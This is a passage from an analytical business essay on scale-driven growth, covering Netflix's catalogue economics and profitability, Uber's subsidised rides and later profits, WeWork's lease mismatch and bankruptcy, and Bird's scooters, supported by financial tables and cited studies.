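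Investors could not be sure at the time that the early profits were real. An analyst writing in the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet found that Netflix had written off about 66 percent of its catalogue's cost. He or she saw no sign of very aggressive accounting, but had expected a higher share if most titles lost 90 percent of their value in four years. Later cash flow is better evidence. In 2025 free cash flow was $9.5 billion against a profit of $11.0 billion, so the profits had not come from writing off programmes too slowly.

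Netflix's debt has shrunk relative to its revenue mainly because revenue has grown. Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported $14.5 billion of debt, about the same as in 2019, while annual revenue had risen from $20.2 billion to $45.2 billion. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating income, was 29.5 percent in 2025, up from 4 percent in 2016.

Netflix's latest results are strong, but its growth has slowed. In the third quarter of 2026 revenue rose 11.8 percent to $12.87 billion and the operating margin reached 34.6 percent, according to Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026). Revenue had grown 17.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Netflix also cut its forecast for 2026 advertising revenue from $3 billion to $2.7 billion and announced layoffs of about 6 percent of its staff. In July it forecast $12.5 billion of free cash flow for the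 year, up from its January forecast of about $11 billion, but its income for the year includes a one-off fee from an abandoned purchase of Warner Bros.

### What 325 million members do to the cost of a catalogue

A streaming service has strong economies of scale because it pays for a programme once, however many people watch it. In its annual report for 2025, Netflix (2026) described its content payments as largely fixed costs, unconnected to the size of its membership. A catalogue costing $10 billion a year works out at $100 per subscriber with 100 million subscribers and $50 with 200 million.

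Netflix's content cost per member did not fall nearly that fast. The table shows each year's streaming revenue and content expense divided by the number of paying members at year-end.

| Year | Members | Revenue per member | Content expense per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 139 million | $111 | $54 |
| 2019 | 167 million | $119 | $55 |
| 2020 | 204 million | $122 | $53 |
| 2025 | 325 million | $139 | $50 |

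Netflix more than doubled its content budget from $7.5 billion in 2018, so by 2025 members got a much larger catalogue for roughly the same cost each. If the budget had stayed at $7.5 billion, content would have cost only $23 per member in 2025. Even with the increase, content expense fell from 49 percent of streaming revenue to 36 percent over the same period.

Scale did more to make Netflix profitable than it appears from the unadjusted figures. Revenue per member rose by $28 over those seven years and content expense per member fell by only $4, which makes higher prices look like the main cause. But American consumer prices rose by more than a quarter in that time. After adjusting for inflation, revenue per member hardly changed and content expense per member fell by about 27 percent.

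A smaller company cannot afford the same catalogue. A rival with 50 million subscribers would need about $27 a month from each of them just to match Netflix's content expense of $16.4 billion a year.

### Disney, Paramount and Warner Bros.

Several established media companies tried to catch up anyway. Disney launched Disney+ in November 2019 at $6.99 a month and passed 100 million subscribers in sixteen months, a number Netflix had taken about ten years to reach. Disney had a famous film library and charged too little to cover its costs. Its streaming division, which also includes Hulu, lost about $4 billion in the 2022 financial year and roughly $11 billion over its first four years.

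Disney's streaming losses were close to Netflix's $10.9 billion cash shortfall, but the two sums measure different things. Netflix ran short of cash, but its subscriptions more than covered its costs when programme spending was spread over several years. Disney reported operating losses even on that basis, so its service needed higher prices or many more subscribers to cover its costs. Disney could absorb the losses because its theme parks and television channels made money. Its streaming business made its first quarterly profit in 2024 and a profit of about $1.3 billion in the 2025 financial year.

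The media analyst Matthew Ball argued in *Netflix Won't Be Felled by Recession, Bond Markets, Debt or Cash Losses* that traditional media companies would struggle to tolerate such losses. A recession would cut their pay-television income just when they needed it for streaming, he wrote, whereas Netflix's shareholders didn't expect dividends or early cash. Disney was more patient than this suggests, but Paramount fits the argument better. Its streaming business lost about $1.8 billion in 2022 and $1.7 billion in 2023, and it has since sought scale by merging.

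In December 2025 Netflix agreed to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO Max. It arranged a temporary loan of up to $42.2 billion, nearly three times its existing debt. Netflix withdrew in February 2026, declining to match a higher offer from Paramount (Netflix, 2026). Paramount's $81 billion purchase then brought HBO Max and Paramount+ under one owner (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026). The merger makes sense if economies of scale matter most, since one owner can spread the cost of a programme over the subscribers of both services.

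### Higher prices

In 2018 American subscribers paid between $7.99 and $13.99 a month, according to Netflix's annual report. By January 2025 the most expensive plan cost $24.99, an increase of 79 percent, while American consumer prices had risen by about a quarter. The cheapest plan still cost $7.99 but now carried advertisements. Global revenue per member rose much less than American list prices, partly because Netflix was growing fast in countries where it charges less.

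Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported further price increases in the United States, Mexico and Spain in the first half of 2026. Few customers seem to have left because of them. Netflix told investors that its cancellation rate was lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026).

Netflix has used all three ways of earning back early spending: members stayed, costs fell relative to revenue, and prices rose. Disney relied more on higher prices. Disney+ without advertisements cost $6.99 a month at launch and has cost $18.99 in the United States since October 2025. In 2019, Disney's shareholders were subsidising households that subscribed to several services, and those households now pay much more for the same combination.

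### How safe the lead is

Customers can easily leave a streaming service because most pay by the month and many subscribe to more than one. Unlike Airbnb, Netflix has only a weak network effect, because a new member in Brazil does little directly for a member in France. New members help existing ones indirectly, since their fees pay for more programmes, their viewing records improve recommendations, and people like to watch what their friends are discussing.

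As in cloud computing, rich competitors can therefore enter the market by spending heavily, as Disney did with the help of its film library. YouTube may be the more serious competitor, because it does have a strong network effect. Its viewers attract people who make videos, and those videos attract more viewers. YouTube pays most of these video makers a share of advertising revenue instead of paying for programmes in advance. Netflix had 9 percent of American television viewing in December 2025, a record for the company but less than YouTube's share.

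Titles also lose value quickly, by more than 90% within four years according to Netflix's accounting, so most of what the company bought with borrowed money before 2020 has already served its purpose. Netflix now pays for replacements out of its own revenue, and spent $17.7 billion on them in 2025. If it stopped, its lead would probably shrink within a few years, even though it would start with hundreds of millions of subscribers.

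## Uber: subsidised rides and the long wait for profit

Uber, the ride-hailing company, spent much of its investors' money on making rides cheap. Netflix could show the programmes it funded with borrowed money to a growing audience for several years, but Uber could not reuse a subsidised ride. The subsidies could pay off only if passengers and drivers kept using Uber after the discounts shrank. Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors and had operating losses of $3 billion or more in each of the three years before its IPO in May 2019. It made its first quarterly operating profit in 2023.

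### From limousines to cheap rides

Travis Kalanick and Garrett Camp founded Uber as a service that let people in San Francisco call a chauffeured black car for one and a half times the price of a taxi, according to *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023), a law review article about start-ups that use investors' money to sell below cost.

The idea that made ride-hailing cheap came from Sunil Paul, whose company Sidecar let ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars. Lyft soon copied it. Uber asked San Francisco's regulators to shut both rivals down, and when the city did nothing, adopted the same model. It could now add drivers as fast as it could sign them up. It also resisted some rules that would have slowed recruitment, such as fingerprint checks on new drivers.

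Uber raised $11 million in 2011, including $9 million from the venture capital firm Benchmark. Two years later it raised $258 million in one round, and by 2019 private investors valued the company at $76 billion. Uber owned few cars or buildings, so it could spend most of the money it raised on growth.

### Paying riders and drivers at once

A ride-hailing company needs drivers nearby to attract passengers, and passengers nearby to attract drivers. Uber subsidised both, giving drivers bonuses for completing a set number of rides and passengers lower fares and free trips. In 2014 Uber advertised a 25 percent cut that made its cheap service, UberX, half the price of a taxi.

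If a passenger pays $10, the driver receives $11, and insurance and card fees cost $2, the company loses $3 on the ride. It can afford this for a few months in a new city, until there are enough drivers and passengers for the service to work without subsidies. Wansley and Weinstein object that Uber kept subsidising rides long after it had reached that point, because Lyft offered nearly the same service and customers chose by price.

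Whether Uber sold rides below cost depends on which costs are included. Uber acknowledged in its IPO filing that its incentives could produce a negative margin in some markets. But in 2019 the rides business as a whole made $2.1 billion in adjusted EBITDA, Uber's preferred measure of profit, which excludes share-based pay, depreciation, interest and tax. The rides figure also excludes head office and central research costs. The average ride therefore brought in more than its direct cost by then, but not enough to cover the company's other costs.

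Uber's food delivery business lost $1.4 billion in 2019 on the same measure. Uber also spent more than $2.5 billion on driverless cars, which Kalanick called "existential" for the company, before abandoning the project. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona.

Banks had talked of an IPO at $120 billion, but Uber went public at $82.4 billion and its value fell to $69.7 billion by the end of the first day. Benchmark still made about $5.8 billion on its investment. People who bought at the IPO price of $45 a share have done much less well. They had gained about 5.5 percent a year by 4 November 2026, when the shares stood at $67.04, according to FinancialContent's *Uber (NYSE:UBER) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026).

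### The price war with Didi

Uber's most expensive competition was in China, against Didi. Didi had formed in 2015 when two Chinese apps merged, one backed by Tencent and the other by the online retailer Alibaba. Both sides paid drivers such large bonuses that some drivers faked trips to collect them. Early in 2016 Kalanick said that Uber was losing more than $1 billion a year in China.

In August 2016 Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi for shares worth 17.7 percent of Didi's economic value, and Didi invested $1 billion in Uber. Days earlier the Chinese government had issued rules that banned ride-hailing companies from pricing below cost to drive out competitors, so the price war would have been hard to continue anyway.

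Uber lost the Chinese market but did well out of leaving it, at least for a time. It had lost about $2 billion there, and at the end of 2018 it valued its Didi shares at about $8 billion. In 2021 Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and by the end of 2022 Uber valued its remaining shares at about $1.8 billion. Uber got its stake because Didi was willing to pay to end the price war, not because of first-scaler advantage.

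Uber made similar deals in Russia and in Southeast Asia, where it sold its business to the local leader, Grab, in 2018 in exchange for Grab shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, held stakes in both Uber and Grab. Singapore's competition authority found that Grab's fares, after discounts, rose by 10 to 15 percent after Uber left, and it fined the two companies S$13 million. Part of that rise may have come from the end of discounts that neither company could have kept up, but it suggests that passengers had gained from the competition.

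O'Reilly adds that Uber stretched itself too thin by competing on so many fronts. He writes that while it fought Didi, Grab and Ola in Asia and Google over driverless cars, Lyft concentrated on the United States and took customers from Uber.

### Why a larger network helped only so much

Uber's network effect is weaker than Airbnb's partly because it works city by city. An Airbnb host in Lisbon is useful to travellers from anywhere, but an extra Uber driver in Chicago does nothing for a passenger in Boston. Travellers link Uber's cities to some extent, because about 40 percent of its American riders take trips outside their home city, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), and they would rather not install a new app in each place. Still, a competitor can start in one city without matching Uber everywhere.

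In a city, more drivers mean shorter waits, but each extra driver helps less than the one before. If free drivers are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is 1/(2√d), where d is the number of free drivers per square kilometre. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many free drivers. The table applies this to an imaginary city of 500 square kilometres where cars travel at 20 kilometres an hour.

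| Free drivers | Average distance to the nearest | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 km | 4.7 minutes |
| 200 | 0.8 km | 2.4 minutes |
| 800 | 0.4 km | 1.2 minutes |

A company with only 50 free drivers is at a real disadvantage. But passengers of a company with 200 wait only about a minute longer than those of a rival with 800, and many people will accept that for a slightly lower fare. Waits are longer on real streets with traffic, but the gains from adding drivers shrink in the same way.

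Drivers and passengers also commonly use two apps. When Uber's bonuses attracted a new driver who also worked for Lyft, Lyft's passengers got shorter waits too. Uber knew this was a problem. Wansley and Weinstein describe a program that used fake Lyft accounts to help track drivers who worked for both companies, so that Uber could outbid Lyft for them. A later program detected the sound of Lyft notifications inside drivers' cars.

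Uber's size could be a disadvantage in a price war. If Uber had 80,000 of a city's 100,000 weekly rides and Lyft had the other 20,000, a $2 fare cut by both companies would cost Uber $160,000 a week and Lyft only $40,000. O'Reilly thinks this helped Lyft gain ground.

Uber had over 90 percent of the American ride-hailing market in early 2015 and about 76 percent by 2023. Some of the drop followed scandals in 2017 and 2018, including Uber's mishandling of an engineer's sexual harassment complaint and a video of Kalanick berating a driver. Passengers who disapproved could switch to another service in a minute. Uber still kept a large lead, though, and has been much more profitable than Lyft, which made its first annual net profit, $23 million, in 2024.

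### The first profits

The table shows Uber's annual operating result in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2018 come from Wansley and Weinstein, and the later ones come from Uber's accounts.

| Year | Operating result | Year | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −0.6 | 2020 | −4.9 |
| 2015 | −1.3 | 2021 | −3.8 |
| 2016 | −3.0 | 2022 | −1.8 |
| 2017 | −4.1 | 2023 | +1.1 |
| 2018 | −3.0 | 2024 | +2.8 |
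| 2019 | −8.6 | 2025 | +5.6 |

The 2019 loss makes Uber's business look worse than it was, because it includes about $4.6 billion of share-based pay, most of which the IPO triggered. The pandemic then sharply reduced demand for rides in 2020. Uber made its first quarterly operating profit, $326 million, in the second quarter of 2023, and an operating profit of $1.06 billion in the third quarter of 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

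Net profit is a poor guide to Uber's recovery. In the third quarter of 2025 the company reported a net profit of $6.6 billion, of which $4.9 billion was a one-off tax benefit. A year later its net profit was only $512 million, although its operating profit had risen 30 percent to $1.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

Uber generated $9.8 billion of free cash flow in 2025. This was well above its operating profit, mainly because Uber pays staff partly in shares and sets money aside for accident claims long before paying out.

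Uber has not yet earned back what it lost. Its operating losses from 2014 to 2022 add up to about $31 billion, and its operating profits from 2023 to 2025 to about $9.5 billion. At the 2025 rate, Uber would need almost four more years to make up the difference, not counting interest. It may take less time, since its profits are still growing quickly.

### Where the profit came from

The four common explanations of Uber's turn to profit are higher fares, a smaller share for drivers, better matching of cars and passengers, and new business in delivery and advertising. The first two are easy to confuse. The table below shows three ways the ride that lost $3 could make $2 instead.

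| | Fare | Driver's pay | Insurance and card fees | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With subsidies | $10 | $11 | $2 | −$3 |
| Higher fare | $15 | $11 | $2 | +$2 |
| Lower driver pay | $10 | $6 | $2 | +$2 |
| Some of each | $13 | $9 | $2 | +$2 |

The company's profit is the same in the last three rows, so it does not show whether riders or drivers paid for the improvement.

Uber's adjusted EBITDA went from a loss of $2.7 billion in 2019 to a profit of $6.5 billion in 2024. Rides contributed $4.4 billion of this $9.2 billion improvement, and delivery contributed $3.8 billion. Most of the rest came from dropping driverless cars and other side projects.

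Economies of scale played a part too. Uber's head office and central research cost about $2.4 billion in 2024, almost the same as in 2019, while gross bookings rose from $65 billion to $163 billion.

Uber's rides business kept $4.20 of every $100 in bookings as profit in 2019 and $7.80 in 2024. At the 2019 share, growth in bookings would have added about $1.4 billion to the profit from rides. The other $3 billion of the increase came from Uber keeping more of each fare.

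#### Higher fares

Wansley and Weinstein cite a 92 percent rise in the price of an American ride-hailing trip between January 2018 and July 2021. O'Reilly argues in his 2024 article that Uber and Lyft became profitable only through "massive price increases" and left customers with fares no better than those of the old taxis.

The 92 percent figure exaggerates the lasting increase in fares. In July 2021 the pandemic had left the companies short of drivers, and the news report from which Wansley and Weinstein took the number attributed the high fares to that shortage. Uber went on making operating losses for two more years. Its profits have since grown without much help from fares. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a call with investors about the third quarter of 2025 that average prices were roughly flat while bookings rose 21 percent, according to AlphaStreet. Higher fares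 probably explain much of the recovery between 2018 and 2023 but little of the growth after that.

#### Drivers' pay

There is good evidence that Uber has taken a larger share of fares, at least in Britain. Binns, Stein, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had obtained their records from Uber. They compared trips before and after 2023, when Uber introduced an algorithm that sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent. Drivers' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before the cost of running a car, fell from just over £22 to just over £19, and drivers spent more time waiting for work.

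The drivers were volunteers, and the study has no comparison group that kept the old system. An influx of new drivers could explain some of the longer waits and lower hourly pay, but it would not by itself explain why Uber kept more of each fare.

Raising fares doesn't necessarily help drivers either. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed American cities where Uber had changed its basic fare. After a fare rise, drivers earned more per hour at first. Some then worked longer hours while passengers took fewer trips, so drivers spent more of their time without a passenger. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings had returned to their earlier level. Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber, which gave them unusually detailed data but also an interest in the result. If the paper is right, drivers' long-run pay depends mostly on what else they could earn,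 and a higher fare mainly shortens passengers' waits.

Drivers earned less during the subsidy years than their gross pay suggested, because they covered their own fuel, repairs and insurance. In *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (2018), Parrott and Reich used trip records from the ride-hailing companies to estimate median earnings of $14.25 an hour after expenses. They found that 85 percent of drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour, the minimum the city then adopted.

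Some drivers also joined on false information. In 2017 Uber paid $20 million to settle a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, which said that Uber had advertised a median income of more than $90,000 a year for its New York drivers when the true figure was $61,000. Wansley and Weinstein point out that subsidies mislead people in a similar way, since a taxi driver who bought a car because Uber paid well could be left with a loan they could not afford when the bonuses ended.

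#### Better matching

Uber uses cars more efficiently than most taxi systems. In several American cities, Cramer and Krueger's *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (2016) found that the share of working time spent with a passenger in the car was about 30 percent higher for UberX drivers than for taxi drivers, and the share of miles about 50 percent higher. In New York, where taxis are easy to hail on busy streets, they did almost as well as UberX. Krueger had earlier done paid work for Uber.

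This helps explain how Uber could undercut taxis, and it means some of the low fares reflected lower costs. It explains the later profit less well. Lyft and many taxi companies soon had similar apps, so competition should have passed most of the saving on to passengers. Uber also already had the advantage during its years of heavy losses.

#### Delivery and advertising

Delivery accounts for about two fifths of the improvement between 2019 and 2024, and it has grown quickly since. In *Uber Earnings*, Szumski (2026), an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, reports that delivery bookings rose 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and came within $1 billion of ride bookings. Szumski attributes the growth to frequent orders, Uber's membership scheme and partnerships with shops such as Costco.

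Advertising may provide much of Uber's delivery profit. Restaurants pay to appear higher in the app, and these ads cost Uber very little to show. By the end of 2025, advertising revenue from delivery exceeded 2 percent of delivery bookings. In 2024, the whole delivery business made a profit of only 3.3 percent of bookings, on Uber's adjusted measure.

Uber can sell delivery more cheaply because it can offer food and groceries to its existing passengers without paying to find them. It reported that 40 percent of its users buy more than one kind of service. A calculation based on rides alone would therefore leave out part of what the subsidies bought. However, Uber did not need a price war with Lyft to start a delivery business, and its American rival DoorDash built a large one without carrying passengers.

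### What riders gained and taxi firms lost

Passengers gained a great deal in the subsidy years. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn, Hall and colleagues (2016) measured the difference between what passengers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. This consumer surplus is normally hard to measure because nobody knows what customers would have paid.

The team, which included Uber employees, used the way Uber rounded its prices. At busy times the app multiplied fares by a number that Uber calculated precisely and then rounded, so passengers saw 1.2 if the calculation gave 1.24 and 1.3 if it gave 1.26. The two groups faced almost identical conditions but different prices, so any difference in how many of them ordered a car was due to the price. By repeating the comparison at each step, the researchers could estimate how many people would still ride as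 fares rose.

"Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus: The Case of Uber" analysed almost 50 million observations from four cities in 2015 and estimated that each dollar spent on UberX gave passengers about $1.60 of surplus. Across the United States, this came to about $6.8 billion that year, around five times Uber's worldwide operating loss.

The estimate is convincing about how much passengers valued a quick, cheap ride, but it is a poor measure of what blitzscaling achieved, because it compares UberX with a world without UberX and leaves out what Lyft or Sidecar would have offered in its place. It also depends on people's immediate reactions to a price. Someone who needs a ride right away may have few alternatives, but over several months they could buy a bicycle or move closer to a train line.

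Taxi companies and their drivers bore much of the cost. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips rose from 12 percent in January 2015 to 76 percent in February 2020. By 2017, Uber and Lyft provided 15 percent of vehicle trips within San Francisco, and taxis provided 1 percent. Most cities fixed taxi fares, so taxi companies could not have cut their prices even if they could have afforded to. Yellow Cab, San Francisco's largest taxi company, filed for bankruptcy in 2016.

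*Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compared American cities that Uber entered earlier with those it entered later. Hourly earnings of employed taxi drivers fell by about 10 percent relative to cities without Uber, but the number of taxi drivers did not fall. The data end in 2015, when ride-hailing was still small in many places, so later losses were probably larger.

Owners of New York taxi licences, called medallions, fared worse. Medallions sold for over $1 million in 2014 and for under $200,000 a few years later. Uber was only part of the cause, because reckless lending had driven up the price before Uber arrived. Many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy a medallion. Wansley and Weinstein report that more than a dozen taxi drivers killed themselves. They acknowledge that the medallion system had kept fares artificially high and that Uber broke it by defying the rules,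 but they doubt that reform had to come at the expense of drivers who had obeyed the law.

### Did capital choose the winner?

Sidecar closed at the end of 2015. It had raised $35.5 million, compared with $7.3 billion for Uber and $2 billion for Lyft. O'Reilly and *Blitzscaling* draw opposite lessons from its closure.

O'Reilly says Paul saw the market first. Paul applied for a patent on GPS ride-hailing in 2000, years before smartphones made it practical, and he asked regulators for permission before launching. Kalanick raised money faster and broke more rules. O'Reilly blames investors' money for the outcome. He thinks that with less capital, more companies would have tried different fares, different pay for drivers and perhaps different business models. Sidecar, for example, let drivers set their own prices and passengers choose among them.

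Hoffman and Yeh reply in Quartz that Paul had every advantage except speed. He had already sold two companies, and his backers included Google Ventures and Richard Branson. They argue that ride-hailing would inevitably end with one or two leaders, so a company that scaled slowly was bound to lose. By their count, Uber and Lyft together had 98 percent of the American market.

Both accounts fit the facts, because Sidecar's slow growth and lack of money were largely the same problem. It could not match its rivals' discounts without more capital, and investors had little reason to back a company that was falling behind. The accounts differ mainly over what would have happened if no company had been able to spend billions.

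Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, in May 2016 after voters upheld a requirement for fingerprint checks on drivers. Several small apps replaced them, including a non-profit called RideAustin, and served the city for a year with very little capital. When a new state law brought Uber and Lyft back in May 2017, RideAustin soon lost more than half its rides, and some of the other small apps closed.

For a year the market worked without a giant company and had not settled on one or two firms, which supports O'Reilly. But passengers left the local apps very quickly once a familiar service returned. Discounts may have drawn them back, or they may have preferred an app that also works in other cities. Only the second explanation would support Hoffman and Yeh.

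Khosrowshahi has since taken a position closer to O'Reilly's. He told investors in February 2026 that transport was too important to be "winner-take-all" or even "winner-take-most". He had a motive for saying so, as he was answering fears that a driverless-car company would take Uber's market. Even so, the small gain from extra drivers and the ease of using two apps suggest that he is right about ride-hailing. Capital probably did more to concentrate this market than Hoffman and Yeh allow, but Uber and Lyft still dominate with smaller subsidies, which suggests that size has some advantage of its own.

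Driverless cars are now testing how much Uber's size protects it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, can enter a city without having to attract drivers. Szumski notes that it has increasingly entered new American cities alone instead of offering its cars through Uber. Uber expects to have about 700 driverless vehicles from its partners in service by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027. It argues that a network with both human drivers and driverless cars keeps the driverless cars busier, since demand in Austin on a typical Monday is only about 45 percent of Saturday's. If too few partners accept this argument, Szumski expects that Uber may have to finance driverless cars itself, which would again require large amounts of capital.

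## WeWork: abundant capital without economies of scale

WeWork leases office buildings long-term, furnishes them, and rents out desks and small offices on short contracts it calls memberships. Adam Neumann and Miguel McKelvey founded it in 2010. By 2019 it had raised over $12 billion, and its largest investor had bought shares at a $47 billion valuation. Unlike Uber, which could add drivers without buying cars, WeWork needed another lease for every 1,200 or so new desks.

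### Long leases and short memberships

Landlords usually want tenants who will stay for many years, but young companies rarely know how many desks they will need even months ahead. WeWork earned its revenue by leasing space from landlords and renting it to members on much shorter contracts. Its American leases ran for about 15 years on average. In June 2019, WeWork owed $47.2 billion in future lease payments, and its members had committed to pay it $4.0 billion, according to the registration statement for its IPO.

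WeWork is most exposed in a recession, when members can leave or ask for a lower price while its rent stays the same. The company warned investors that it had never been through a global downturn.

WeWork was already losing almost as much as it took in. The table is in millions of dollars, and the 2019 operating and net losses are rounded.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Net loss borne by WeWork's own shareholders |
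|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 436 | 396 | 430 | 430 |
| 2017 | 886 | 932 | 933 | 884 |
| 2018 | 1,822 | 1,691 | 1,927 | 1,611 |
| First half of 2019 | 1,535 | 1,370 | 900 | 690 |

In 2018 WeWork spent $1.93 for every dollar of revenue. Press reports of its losses varied because journalists used different measures. *WeWork's IPO Filing Reveals Revenue Growth and Cash Burn* (Baker and Huet, 2019) reported a loss of $690 million for the first half of 2019, which understates the losses of the business. The figure leaves out losses that fell on outside shareholders in WeWork's subsidiaries, and it was further reduced by a $486 million paper gain on financial instruments held by a related party. The operating loss is the better guide because neither adjustment affects it.

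### Why growth did not make desks cheaper

Suppose a company leases buildings with 1,000 desks each. Rent and upkeep cost $5 million a year per building, and the head office costs $50 million a year no matter how many buildings it leases.

| Buildings | Rent and upkeep per desk | Head office per desk | Total per desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $500 | $5,500 |
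| 1,000 | $5,000 | $50 | $5,050 |

Growing from 10 to 100 buildings nearly halves the cost per desk, but growing from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by only another 8 percent, because each new building adds its own rent. A company with 100 buildings can therefore charge nearly the same price as a rival with 1,000. Netflix, by contrast, spreads the cost of one catalogue over all its subscribers.

WeWork's accounts fit this pattern. Rent took 58 percent of membership revenue in 2016 and 56 percent in 2017. Lease costs took 62 percent in the first half of 2018 and 65 percent a year later, although the number of locations had grown from 279 to 507. The lease cost per member was about $4,100 a year in the first half of 2019, roughly the same as a year before. Cleaning, utilities and the other costs of running a building fell slightly as a share of membership revenue, from 20 to 17 percent.

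Even general and administrative expenses barely fell as a share of revenue, from 26 percent in 2016 to 25 percent in the first half of 2019, although WeWork was by then bringing in revenue seven times as fast.

WeWork replied that its losses were a choice. It told investors that profitability depended largely on "levers we control", because it could stop opening buildings and let the existing ones fill up. Estates Gazette reported that only 30 percent of its sites were mature.

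According to its filing, WeWork spent the equivalent of 62 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2019 on locations that had not yet opened, developing new markets, and sales and marketing. By a rough estimate, its operating loss would have fallen from 89 to 27 percent of revenue without this spending. About 83 percent of its desks had members, and filling the rest at the same price would have added about $270 million in revenue. Even with both changes, WeWork would still have lost around $140 million in six months.

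The test is too generous to WeWork in one way, because a company whose members can leave at short notice has to do some marketing. It is too harsh in two others, because WeWork could have cut its head office, and its accounts spread rent evenly over each lease, so some of the recorded rent was not yet due in cash. Growth probably did cause most of WeWork's losses, as the company claimed, and it might have made a modest profit once mature. IWG, the company behind Regus offices, already had. According to Axios' *WeWork files for long-awaited IPO*, IWG was profitable in the first half of 2019 on revenue of about $1.57 billion, almost the same as WeWork's. But modest profits in a business with little protection from competitors could not justify a $47 billion valuation.

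WeWork's own measures made the buildings look better. Weinberg pointed out in *Can WeWork Make Money?* that although the company emphasised that it was spending less to fit out each desk, it was spending significantly more to lease and market them. WeWork also published an example in which new locations made a 30 percent margin with every desk full.

The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) questioned that example in correspondence with The We Company (2019), WeWork's parent, and the company then deleted it. The staff also objected to "contribution margin", WeWork's measure of how profitable its locations were. One version counted rent only when it fell due, and landlords gave WeWork nine months free on average.

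For example, a company signs a 15-year lease with nine free months and then pays $100,000 a month. It opens the building after five months, and members' fees exceed running costs other than rent by $100,000 a month. The building seems to earn $100,000 a month for four months and nothing after that. Spreading the rent evenly over the whole lease gives a more accurate profit of $5,000 a month once the building is open. A company that keeps opening buildings always has some in their free months, so its overall results look better than those of its established buildings.

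### Discounts against smaller rivals

WeWork used its capital to undercut other co-working companies. Wansley and Weinstein collect accounts from several of them. The founder of NextSpace said that WeWork opened within a few blocks of every NextSpace site and charged slightly less. The owner of Blankspaces cut his average monthly price per desk from $550 to $450 and then $350. Another competitor accidentally received a WeWork email meant for one of his clients and headed "A Year of Office Space, On Us".

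NextSpace could not raise money to fight back, because venture capitalists asked why they should back it instead of WeWork. These accounts come from rivals, but WeWork's losses make them easy to believe. Members gained from the discounts at the smaller companies' expense. WeWork gained less than it seemed to, because members who had moved for a cheaper desk could move again.

### The failed IPO and the bankruptcy

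WeWork filed for its IPO on 14 August 2019. Investors disliked its losses and the fact that Neumann would control a majority of the votes. They also disliked a deal, later reversed, in which WeWork had issued about $5.9 million of partnership interests to a company he managed in return for rights to the word "we". Within weeks Fortune (2019) was citing reports that WeWork might list at a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion. WeWork postponed the IPO in September, and Neumann resigned as chief executive.

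WeWork had counted on its IPO for cash. It had also arranged to borrow up to $6 billion if the IPO raised at least $3 billion, so it lost access to as much as $9 billion when it postponed the offering. SoftBank, its largest investor, rescued the company with a package that included an offer to buy $3 billion of shares from existing shareholders, according to slides from NYU Stern.

The pandemic then emptied offices around the world. WeWork finally went public in October 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, and was worth $9.5 billion after its first day of trading. In the third quarter of that year, it lost $844 million on revenue of $661 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 6 November 2023, according to Davis Polk's *WeWork emerges from chapter 11*.

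American bankruptcy law lets a company get out of leases, and WeWork used it to get the lower costs that growth had never brought. It renegotiated more than 190 leases and left more than 170 sites, cutting its yearly rent and related costs by over $800 million and its future rent by more than half, according to GlobeSt's *WeWork Finishes Its Global Restructuring and Exits Bankruptcy* (2024). Lenders exchanged $4 billion of debt for shares.

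Landlords bore part of the losses, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. SoftBank lost most of its investment, which Calcalist put at about $18 billion and Wansley and Weinstein put at more than $20 billion. It kept a minority stake, while the property software company Yardi became the main shareholder.

WeWork remains a sizeable business, with more than 600 locations in July 2026, according to the International WELL Building Institute's *WeWork Pursues WELL Coworking Rating Across Its Global Portfolio* (2026). The company says it has half a million members, about as many as in June 2019. CRE Daily's *WeWork Comeback Marks New Era Of Growth And Profitability* reports that after the bankruptcy it had no debt and six months of positive earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It now grows partly through management agreements, under which it runs space without carrying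 the whole lease. Customers wanted what WeWork sold, but the prices they paid did not cover its rents.

### Bird's scooters

Bird, which rented out electric scooters by the minute, had better economics than WeWork in theory. A city with more riders can support more scooters, so riders are closer to the nearest scooter and each scooter is still in use as much of the time. Bird also grew even faster than WeWork. It launched in Santa Monica in September 2017, investors valued it at $2 billion by June 2018, and it reached 120 cities within fourteen months of its launch.

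But Bird's riders could take whichever scooter was nearest, and competitors such as Lime could buy scooters from similar Chinese suppliers. Bird put more scooters on pavements than it needed, and by its own figures, wear on them cost about a quarter of the revenue from each ride. It later more than doubled its price per minute and designed sturdier scooters, but at the time of its 2021 merger with a shell company, it was still losing $9.66 for every $10 of revenue.

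Bird went bankrupt in December 2023, six weeks after WeWork. Its founder, Travis VanderZanden, had sold $44 million of his shares in June 2018.

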